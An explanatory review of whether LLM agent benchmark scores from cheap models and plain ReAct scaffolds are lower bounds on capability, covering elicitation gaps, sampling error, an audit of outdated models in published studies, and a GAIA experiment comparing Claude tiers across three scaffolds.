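# Whether tests of LLM agents on small models and simple scaffolds understate what agents can do

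## What an agent score measures and when it is a lower bound

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next action. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded, and usually report the share of tasks solved as the main result. Many of these scores come from small or cheap models running in a very simple program. Benchmark papers often describe such scores as lower bounds, which can mean that the same model would do at least as well with better support or that a better model would do at least as well, and these two claims need different evidence.

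The model only produces text. Separate software, called a scaffold or harness, turns that text into actions. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six functions: it converts raw tool output into something the model can read, selects the instructions and history for the next prompt, controls retries and stopping, carries out the proposed actions, stores memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. Two evaluators testing the same model may use scaffolds that differ in all six.

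They may also differ in the model's settings. Companies sell models in tiers. Anthropic's range from the small, cheap Haiku models through Sonnet to the more expensive Opus models. Most current models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how long that chain can get. A token budget caps the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent may read and write on one task. At the end, a scorer determines whether the task counts as solved, such as by comparing the answer with a stored one, running software tests or having another language model judge it.

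### One run of a ReAct agent

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds written thoughts to the ordinary loop in which an agent acts and observes. This expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context that the model reads before its next action. Besides writing thoughts, the paper's question-answering agent had three actions, all on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer.

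In an invented task, a shop's agent receives the question "How many of Lena Ortiz's March orders arrived late?" It has tools for finding customers, listing orders, checking deliveries and finishing. The model writes that it needs her orders and calls the order tool with her name. The scaffold runs the call and appends the result, which is an error because the tool requires a customer number. The model notes the problem, calls the customer tool and gets the number 4417. It calls the order tool again with that number and gets three March orders with their promised dates. It then gets the actual dates from the delivery tool, compares them with the promised ones, writes that two parcels came late, and finishes with the answer 2. The scorer records a success because this matches the stored answer.

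The run took five model calls, so under a limit of four it would have counted as a failure, even though the model could have repaired every mistake it made. Such limits are common and vary a good deal. Yao and colleagues limited their agent to seven steps on one dataset and five on another because they had found that more steps did not help.

The example also shows that long runs are expensive because the scaffold sends the whole history again at each call. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and every step adds 300, the five calls together read 8,000 tokens. A run of fifty steps would read about 417,000, roughly fifty times as much text for ten times as many steps. Providers charge less for cached text, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

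Two ReAct scaffolds can also differ in how the model calls tools. The 2024 version of WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, extracted each tool call from free-form text. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) kept the loop but switched to the structured tool-calling interface that model providers now offer, where the model fills in typed fields. That change alone removed the formatting failures that had dominated the 2024 results. A reader who sees only "ReAct" in a methods section cannot tell which interface produced the score.

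### Why evaluators choose cheap models and a plain loop

Cost is the simplest reason evaluators test agents on small models and simple scaffolds. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-step tool calling, reports that running every model as a ReAct agent would have been very expensive, so it ran only four that way and gave each ten turns. Varying the scaffold multiplies the cost. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) pairs nine models with five harnesses, for 45 systems in total, and its Anthropic models are two Haikus and a Sonnet, with no Opus.

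The other reason is comparability, which *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) explains most fully. VAKRA is an IBM benchmark of more than 8,000 callable functions in 62 domains, and it runs every model in the same ReAct agent. Naik, Murthi and colleagues chose ReAct because it is minimal and works with any model. Since it has no built-in planner, they argue, the scores reflect the model and owe little to harness engineering. ReAct also makes the model write down why it picks a tool and where the arguments come from, which they say helps when a domain offers up to 328 tools and leaves a trace that people can read. Another advantage they give is that errors and empty results return to the model as observations, so it can correct itself within the same attempt, as the shop agent did. Because of cost, they ran Claude Opus 4.7, the most expensive kind of model in their set, on only a subset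 of the tasks.

These are good reasons for a common baseline, but they don't make it neutral, because the same loop may suit some models better than others. For example, when Yao and colleagues prompted two smaller versions of Google's PaLM model, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared, because the small models had trouble learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples in the prompt. After the models were trained on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did best of the four.

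### Capability as a maximum

To say that a score lies below a model's ability, one needs a definition of ability that does not depend on the scaffold the evaluator happened to use. Write p(M, h, b) for the true success rate of model M in scaffold h with budget b: the share of tasks of a given kind that it would solve, averaged over endlessly many attempts. Then fix a class H of scaffolds and a class B of budgets. The model's capability is the highest true success rate it reaches anywhere in those classes:

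C(M) = max p(M, h, b), over all h in H and all b in B.

An evaluator who tests one setting, h₀ with b₀, estimates p(M, h₀, b₀). If that setting belongs to the stated classes, its true rate cannot exceed C(M), because C(M) is the maximum over all settings in those classes. This is true regardless of how language models work. It also remains true when new scaffolds are added to H, because they can raise the maximum but never lower it.

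The elicitation gap is the difference between C(M) and the measured rate, and elicitation is the work of closing it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break up a task, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and groups of model instances that criticise one another.

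Yao and colleagues tested the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The model answered 27.4% correctly in the plain ReAct loop, and 35.1% when the agent fell back on a majority vote among 21 sampled chains of reasoning whenever ReAct ran out of steps. The first score was therefore a lower bound on the model's ability on those questions and, sampling error aside, was at least 7.7 points too low. The two scores don't show how much more a better scaffold could have added.

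The classes H and B have to be explicit. Without limits the maximum is meaningless, since a scaffold with the answers written into it would give every model 100%. *HARBOR* (2026), a proposal for automatic harness search, looks for the configuration with the highest pass rate among those whose expected cost per task stays under a set ceiling. Ten on/off features already make 1,024 possible scaffolds, so in practice evaluators report the best of a handful. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use the best score a model achieved among the harnesses they tried as their reference. That score will usually be below the true maximum over a wide class, but picking the highest of several noisy scores also biases it upward. *HARBOR* also reports the number of tasks that at least one of its configurations passed, which is more generous still because no single configuration has to pass them all.

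The scaffold that gives the highest score can also differ between models. *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (2025) compared scaffolds for controlling drones, including a bare loop of actions and ReActEval, which adds reasoning and checking steps. On medium-difficulty tasks, the smallest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, got 21 of 36 actions right in the bare loop and 13 in ReActEval. The full GPT-4.1 got 34 right in ReActEval, while larger models got 32 or 33 in the bare loop. With only 36 actions, the larger models' difference of one or two could be noise, but the small model's drop of eight is less likely to be. An evaluator who chose the best scaffold for a large model and then used it to test a small one would have badly understated what the small model can do.

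### What the bound depends on

Mathematically, a true success rate cannot exceed the maximum. Several conditions must hold for a published score to be a true success rate and for the success to be the model's own. If any of them fails, the score can exceed what the model can do.

For a score to be a lower bound, the scorer must not accept wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers makes the score too low, so it remains a lower bound, but accepting wrong ones can raise it above what the agent can do. In the shop example, a judge that accepted "some of her orders were late" would credit a model that never checked a date. To guard against this, Naik and colleagues' scorer first reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether the results contain all the required information. A language model judge decides unclear cases, and assesses the final answer only after this check. Faults in the questions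 mostly lower the score. When three annotators checked 60 of VAKRA's multi-hop questions, which need several linked tool calls, 87% met the bar for high quality. If some of the rest are unanswerable, an agent loses points on them however capable its model is.

The model must also make the decisions that solve the task. Suppose the shop's scaffold looked up the customer, compared the dates in ordinary code and gave the model the sentence "two orders were late" to repeat. Almost any model would succeed, so success would show very little about the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, a harness that is hard for a particular model to use can keep it from showing what it can do, while one with extensive task-specific support can raise the score by doing part of the work. Every scaffold does some of the work, so there is no sharp line between these two kinds. A workable rule is to admit into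 H only scaffolds that contain no stronger model and that an engineer could write without knowing the individual tasks.

If the tasks and their solutions appeared in the model's training data, or if the agent can open the file that holds the stored answers, a high score measures memory or access to the answers. The inequality for p(M, h, b) still holds for those leaked tasks, but it does not give a lower bound for fresh tasks of the same kind, which are what readers care about. Even when no answers have leaked, a score may not carry over to real work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same source, but that applying the figure to real work also requires assuming that the test tasks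 are a good proxy for the real ones.

Sampling error is the remaining condition, and authors who call a score a lower bound often leave it out. Suppose an agent solves 6 of 50 tasks, or 12%. The true success rate in that setting could easily be lower, and a run of good luck is no floor. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that behaves well with small counts, gives the range

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

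where p̂ is the observed share, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.12 and n = 50 the centre is 14.7% and the half-width 9.1 points, so the interval runs from about 6% to about 24%. The defensible floor is therefore 6%, half the headline figure. Had the agent solved 60 of 500 tasks, the same 12%, the interval would run from about 9% to 15%.

The upper end of that interval, 24%, limits the true rate only for this model in this scaffold with this budget. C(M) could be higher, since an untried scaffold might do far better. The calculation also treats the 50 tasks as independent draws with one attempt each. Tasks that share a database or a template provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. A task can also pass in one run and fail in another, which *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of harness costs, calls a "flip". If an evaluator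 runs a benchmark several times and publishes the best run, lucky flips bias the score upward, and the interval above does not account for that bias.

### From a plain scaffold to a better one, and from a small model to a large one

When all these conditions hold, a model's score in a plain scaffold is a lower bound on what the same model can do at its best. This follows from the definition of capability, even if no better scaffold exists, in which case the score equals the capability.

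When a paper tests a cheap model and concludes that "agents" can do at least this much, the conclusion is usually meant to apply to a larger model, perhaps one that was too expensive to test. By definition, p(small, h₀, b₀) ≤ C(small), but C(small) ≤ C(large) is an empirical claim that the larger model, given its own best scaffold, does at least as well on these tasks as the smaller one. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but the evidence for it has to come from tests of both models.

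VAKRA has a case that looks like an exception. On tasks where each question needs a single call to a specialised function, IBM's Granite-4h-small, with 32 billion parameters, scored 50.0%. Qwen3.5-397B, with more than twelve times as many parameters, scored 46.7%, and the large open-weight model GLM-5.1 scored 47.5%. These are near ties, because with 1,597 tasks the 95% margin on a difference between two such scores is about 3.5 points if the scores are treated as independent samples. (A task-by-task comparison might be more precise.) On the benchmark's two harder styles of function, which require the agent to combine several calls, Qwen led Granite by 42.3% to 28.1% and by 47.8% to 26.1%. The models come from different companies, so this compares models of different sizes rather than tiers within one company's range. Every model also ran in the same ReAct loop, so the results compare p at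 one setting and leave the two maxima unknown. The case does suggest that the assumption is less safe on easy tasks, where size helps little, than on tasks that are hard for the small model.

Combining the two inferences makes a small model's score in a plain loop a lower bound on a large model's score in a good scaffold, but the large model's score may be much higher. A lower bound gives only the direction of the error, and for most decisions the size matters more.

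### Three views of the same number

Researchers who treat agent scores as lower bounds emphasize the methods evaluators have not tried. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success shows the capability is present, and that safety measures have to guard against at least that much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which uses a single ReAct-style scaffold, presents its results as a "conservative lower bound" on what reproducible methods can achieve. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If gains of that size are typical, an agent's score with a simple scaffold is far below what it could achieve with better elicitation.

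Others find that the scaffold adds little once the model is good. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In their statistical model of task success, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. But these shares depend on what the experimenters vary, and they compared two simple, very similar scaffolds (ReAct and structured tool calling) across three quite different models (GPT-4o from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B). The result is good evidence that swapping one simple loop for another hardly matters, but weak evidence about elaborate scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* gives better evidence about those, since it compares full coding harnesses on two models.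 Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, so the same harnesses might have produced very different scores under a tight token budget.

A third group holds that a score describes a model and scaffold together and is not a bound on either alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where they write the score as B(M, H). Their clearest example is SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. The scores of six leading models in the standard scaffold spanned only 4.9 points, about half of that difference. These figures come from leaderboards, not a controlled experiment.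 A more controlled comparison, Claw-SWE-Bench, held the prompt, budget, workspace and scorer fixed. Changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026). *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 configurations and found that model rankings and the best harness for each model changed with the task, though it counted only one run per task and its settings did not fully match.

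This third view is right about rankings. If one model's score comes from a plain loop and another's from a harness its maker tuned, the difference between the scores doesn't bound the difference between the models. But a score can still be a lower bound on what a single model can do. The 45.9% was a valid lower bound for Opus 4.5 if the conditions held, and the later 55.4% is consistent with that. The main dispute is over how large the elicitation gap is, and settling it takes experiments that hold the model fixed and change one ingredient at a time.

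## How often published studies test older or cheaper models

Elicitation gaps would matter less if most published tests already used the strongest models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the research literature is from that. After registering their analysis plan, they searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 on large language models or on named ones such as ChatGPT and Claude. Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 papers that test at least one named model on an applied task and report a quantitative result. They set out to cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Medicine is the largest of these five fields, and many papers fall into a mixed residual group.

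A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers with a readable PDF. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the results. The papers aren't all about agents, and few report using tools or a scaffold, so they are evidence about how researchers choose and describe models in general, and only indirectly about agent benchmarks.

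### Distance in ECI points

Age is a poor measure of how capable a model is, because companies release several tiers at once. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. It draws on item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In a standard model of this type, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

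σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting all these numbers together makes it possible to compare two models that took different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models have a meaning.

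For each paper, the gap is the ECI of the best model publicly available on the day of the test minus the ECI of the best model the paper tested. A paper that tests one strong model alongside five weak ones therefore counts as close to the frontier. The ECI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so a study that ran the leading model with reasoning switched off would still have a gap of zero. Any loss from poor settings is in addition to the gap.

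The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score. The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points, and about one paper in six had a gap of zero. The median is roughly 30% larger than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the median gap equals about nine months of progress.

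The gap can also be roughly converted into the length of tasks agents can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points is about two doublings, so the best agent available could have handled tasks about four times as long, though the relation may not have held since the launch.

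The gap also grew by 4.07 points per year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in papers improved by roughly 8 points a year, about two-thirds as fast. In papers from the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

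Gringras and Salahshoor point to slow peer review and price as causes, since a large reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller or non-reasoning one from the same company. They do not estimate how much each contributes. Some results are published faster. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, counts the days from the release of the newest tested model to publication. It gives 49 days for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work tasks, 60 for a preprint on olympiad problems, and about 189 for a journal article on medical reasoning.

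### What missing test dates do to the median

Only 877 of 4,757 full texts (18.4%) state when the researchers ran their tests. For all other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the tested model's release date if that was later.

The assumed test date has a large effect on the gap because the best available model keeps improving while the tested model's score stays fixed. Suppose a hypothetical paper published on 1 September 2025 tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, as its best model. If the tests ran on publication day, the best available model was GPT-5, at 150, and the gap is 20 points. If they ran 180 days earlier, the best was OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI puts at 142.7, and the gap is 12.7. If they ran in October 2024, the best was o1-mini, at 136.6, and the gap is 6.6.

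Across the whole sample, the median gap also shrinks, from 14.84 points with no assumed delay between testing and publication to 3.83 points with a delay of 365 days. The first figure is roughly the gap on the day a paper appears, while figures that assume a delay estimate the gap on the day of the test. Among the 746 scored papers that state their test date, and so need no assumption, the median is 3.52 points.

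The 3.52 figure is a third of the headline figure of 10.45, but the 746 papers behind it are not a random sample. About 28% of the medical papers with full text give a date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects both the assumed dates and which papers report dates. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would better separate these effects.

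The rule also probably dates many tests too late, because the 180 days approximate only the time from submission to publication, and researchers run their experiments before they submit. For journal articles, this makes the gap look too large. Preprints appear within days of submission, so for them the rule probably makes the gap look too small. The median stayed positive under every delay they tried, so the sign of the result is secure, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10 points.

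Identifying the models also required assumptions. Many researchers report only that they tested "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models, and Gringras and Salahshoor counted these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Under this rule, the best model in 810 papers from 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers mentioned GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 by name. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned a model by date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

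### Model age, tier and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. The first is the model's age. The second is its tier, because some researchers test a cheaper model when its maker already sells a better one of the same generation. The third is the settings, such as reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompt, which papers often leave out.

To measure the effect of tier, the audit used papers whose model had a stronger sibling in the same family, released within 90 days of it and available at the time of the test. Across the 4,014 papers that qualified, the median gap between the tested model and its stronger sibling was 12.63 points. This median doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the calculation excludes papers whose model had no such sibling. It also depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo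 and GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the difference 91 days, which is outside the window, and correcting it lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier gap is zero. This part of the audit is therefore mostly about chatbots from 2023, and measuring the effect of tier on agents requires testing several tiers on the same agent tasks.

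The evidence on settings is about whether papers report them. Among papers on reasoning models, 23 of 1,044 abstracts (2.2%) and 111 of 524 full texts (21.2%) state whether reasoning was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts state whether the model had tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) report every setting that applied to their model, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

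Researchers may have used good settings without reporting them. For example, they may have switched reasoning on and not mentioned it, so nobody can convert the missing settings into ECI points and add them to the gap.

### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than the specific models tested, which makes it harder for readers to allow for an old or cheap model. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication. The estimate depends on a coding rule that counts "LLMs like ChatGPT-4" as a general claim. It also includes a correction, because DeepSeek's coding missed about a quarter of the general claims that human coders found. In the 231 papers with agreed human codes, the share was 53.2%.

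Some of these general claims may be well supported, since the coding does not distinguish a paper that tested ten leading models from one that tested a single weak one. A stricter count includes only papers with a gap of at least 12 points, at least one shortfall in elicitation or its reporting, and a general conclusion without any human comparison. In the fields where a human comparison was expected, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions.

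Gringras and Salahshoor give a composite example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini on written medical cases, without reasoning or tools, and concludes in its abstract that LLMs fail at diagnosis. If the scoring is sound, the result is a lower bound on what GPT-4o mini can do, but the abstract presents it as an upper bound on what any model can do.

### The product of nine factors

To illustrate how such shortfalls might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They multiply it by nine factors, each meant to give the share of performance that survives one downgrade:

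G = G₁ × G₂ × … × G₉ ≈ 0.123.

The result is 9.9%, or about an eighth of the starting score. They present this as an illustration, and its ingredients show why it cannot be a measurement. The first four factors come from these comparisons:

| Intended downgrade | What the scores compare | Scores | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, Claude Opus 4 without | 80.8%, 72.5% | 0.90 |
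| Lower tier | Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5%, 63.7% | 0.88 |
| Weaker scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 63.7%, 33.6% | 0.53 |
| No tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both in SWE-agent | 33.6%, 23.2% | 0.69 |

The model changes in every row. The third row matters most because it has the largest single loss, which Gringras and Salahshoor attribute to SWE-agent, an academic coding scaffold. For another of their nine factors, they use Anthropic's own scores for two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.4% for the earlier and 49.0% for the later. If the SWE-agent run used the earlier version, that model scored almost the same in SWE-agent as in Anthropic's scaffold, and the drop from 63.7% to 33.6% is nearly all due to the older model. The calculation would then count the difference between model versions twice.

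The fourth row compares two companies' models in the same scaffold and has no run without tools. The other five factors are estimates, some drawn from tests of mathematical reasoning. None of the nine factors comes from changing one setting on SWE-bench Verified while keeping the model fixed.

Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent. Suppose switching off reasoning and removing a planning scaffold each leave 80% of a model's performance, for a product of 64%. If the model can plan through its own reasoning when the scaffold is gone, losing both could leave much less than 64%. If the same fifth of the tasks requires both, losing both still leaves 80%. Small errors also compound across nine factors. Nine factors of 0.95 multiply to 0.63, while nine of 0.90 multiply to 0.39.

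### Old models and wrong conclusions

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies. A paper that tested a model far behind the frontier may still have reached a conclusion that holds for the best model, because the task is hard for every model or because the old model already did it well. The ECI is a general index, so a 10-point difference may not mean much on a particular medical or legal task.

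One of their tests indirectly addresses whether old models lead to pessimistic conclusions. They expected papers with negative findings to have larger gaps than papers with positive ones, but found no sign of this. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The comparison covers papers on different tasks, and it doesn't show whether any one negative finding would hold with a better model.

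They propose better reporting through a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Journals would reject without review any paper that omits the exact model version, the level of capability it makes claims about (the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier) or, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these details would take about two sentences. The rule in the separate full specification instead requires the model version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. There is a strong case for including the date, because the median gap changes so much depending on what date is assumed. For agent studies, even the 13-item checklist is incomplete, because it covers tools and scaffold but has no heading that mentions the total token budget or the scorer.

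## Three model tiers in three scaffolds on GAIA

An evaluator has to run the same tasks with every combination of model tier and scaffold to separate their effects. Starace (2026) did this with five models and three scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, after registering the hypotheses and analysis plan. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are three tiers of Anthropic's range. The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, are flagships from Google and OpenAI.

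GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with 466 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One question asks for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson single. The scorer compares a short answer with a stored one, so no language model judges the result. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 (the easiest) and 86 from Level 2, all with public answers, and none from Level 3. Each model was to try each question three times in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs.

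### How the scaffolds work

The baseline is the ReAct agent from Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark implementations. The agent can use a command line, Python and a web browser.

In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles. The planner reads the question and writes a short list of steps, without calling tools or attempting an answer. The actor carries out the steps with tools and submits an answer. The rater then judges whether the answer is correct and in the requested format, and either ends the run or gives a reason to continue. If the run continues, the planner revises the plan using the rater's comments and what the actor has already tried. The rater can't see the stored answer, so its verdict is only the model's assessment of its own work.

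In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a detailed plan without using tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt, follows it using tools, and gives its answer. The plan is never revised, and no separate step checks the answer.

In the shop example, the ReAct agent adapted as soon as the order tool required a customer number. A planner without tools might have missed that requirement, and the executor would then have had to depart from the plan. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a failed round could lead to a new plan.

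None of the three is a maker's own harness, such as Claude Code, so the results don't include whatever such a harness might add.

### Accuracy for each model and scaffold

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a correct answer. A software fault cut short some of the Claude runs. The main figures count those runs as failures, and the figures in brackets exclude them.

| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
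|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9 | 45.9 (48.3) | 22.6 (23.4) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0 | 73.0 (78.9) | 73.0 (79.5) |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0 | 76.1 (80.7) | 70.4 (83.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
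| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

With all runs counted, replacing Haiku with Opus in the same scaffold raised the Level 2 score by 24 to 43 points. Changing the scaffold around one model moved it by 6 to 20 points. But replacing Sonnet with Opus added only 4 to 8 points, less than changing the scaffold did. Sonnet in planner-actor-rater beat Opus in ReAct, 62.0% to 55.8%, so comparing the two models in different scaffolds could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

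If an evaluator had tested only Haiku in ReAct on Level 2 and reported its 31.4% as a lower bound on what agents can do, the bound would have been valid but at least 38 points too low, because Opus scored 69.8% in planner-actor-rater. Switching the model first attributes 24 of those points to the model and 14 to the scaffold, while switching the scaffold first attributes 27 to the model and 11 to the scaffold. There is no single correct split, because the result depends on the order: planner-actor-rater helped Opus a little more than it helped Haiku.

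A more structured scaffold can also lower scores. Haiku's Level 1 score fell by half when it moved from ReAct to planner-then-executor. Haiku scored 45.9% with planner-actor-rater, which has the same tools as planner-then-executor, so the tools are an unlikely cause. A small model may write poor plans and then fail to recover from them, but the experiment did not isolate this.

### Runs lost to a software fault

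Starace measured sensitivity to the scaffold as the best of a model's three scores minus the worst:

| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
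| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Opus's Level 2 gap is 14 points with all runs included and 28 without the runs ended by a software fault. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code for failed web fetches that its published software library could not read, and this error ended the run. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish. The fault ended 314 of these, all of them Claude runs in the two structured scaffolds. On Level 2, it ended 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs and 53 of its 258 planner-then-executor runs, but none of its ReAct runs.

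Counting these runs as failures attributes a fault in the software library to the scaffold. Removing them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished, which may be too generous, because the fault struck runs that fetched web pages and their questions may be harder than average. With Opus, the planner-actor-rater scaffold's lead over ReAct would be 14.0 points if all 43 of its affected runs had failed anyway, and 30.6 if all had succeeded. The figure of 28 is therefore near the top of the possible range.

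Starace's third analysis keeps only the questions on which every combination of model and scaffold finished at least one run. It gives a gap of 13.7 points, but this is inconclusive because it still counts the interrupted runs on those questions as failures. All of Opus's faulty runs were second or third attempts, so comparing the scaffolds on its first attempts alone would avoid the fault and still cover all 86 questions.

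At Level 1, removing the faulty runs instead shrinks Opus's gap from 12.6 points to 2.9. Opus had scored highest with ReAct there mainly because the fault had lowered its scores in the other two scaffolds.

### The prediction about stronger models

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, because a capable model needs less help. To test this, Starace fitted a logistic regression to the individual runs:

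log(p / (1 − p)) = a + s + m + d + ℓ + q,

where p is the probability that a run succeeds, a is a constant, s is the effect of the scaffold, m that of the model, ℓ that of the level and q that of the individual question. The term d is an extra effect for each combination of scaffold and model. If scaffolds helped every model equally on this scale, all the d terms would be zero. The data clearly reject that (p < 0.0001, with or without the faulty runs), so the effect of the scaffold does differ between models.

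However, the results did not follow the predicted pattern. With the faulty runs removed, moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's odds of success by 3.3, compared with 1.9 for Haiku and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The best-minus-worst gap shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus at Level 1, as predicted, but at Level 2 it was largest for Opus.

Starace offers two explanations and says the data aren't enough to choose between them. One is that a poor scaffold leaves more of a strong model's ability unused on hard tasks. The other is a ceiling effect. Opus scores above 80% on the easy questions in all three scaffolds, so its scores have little room to differ there and more room on the harder questions.

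The finding that Opus gained the most depends on how one counts the runs that the fault interrupted. If they count as failures, planner-actor-rater multiplies the odds by 1.5 for both Opus and Haiku. The prediction still fails, but only because the gaps follow no clear order, since Sonnet's gap is the smallest of the three Claude models at both levels.

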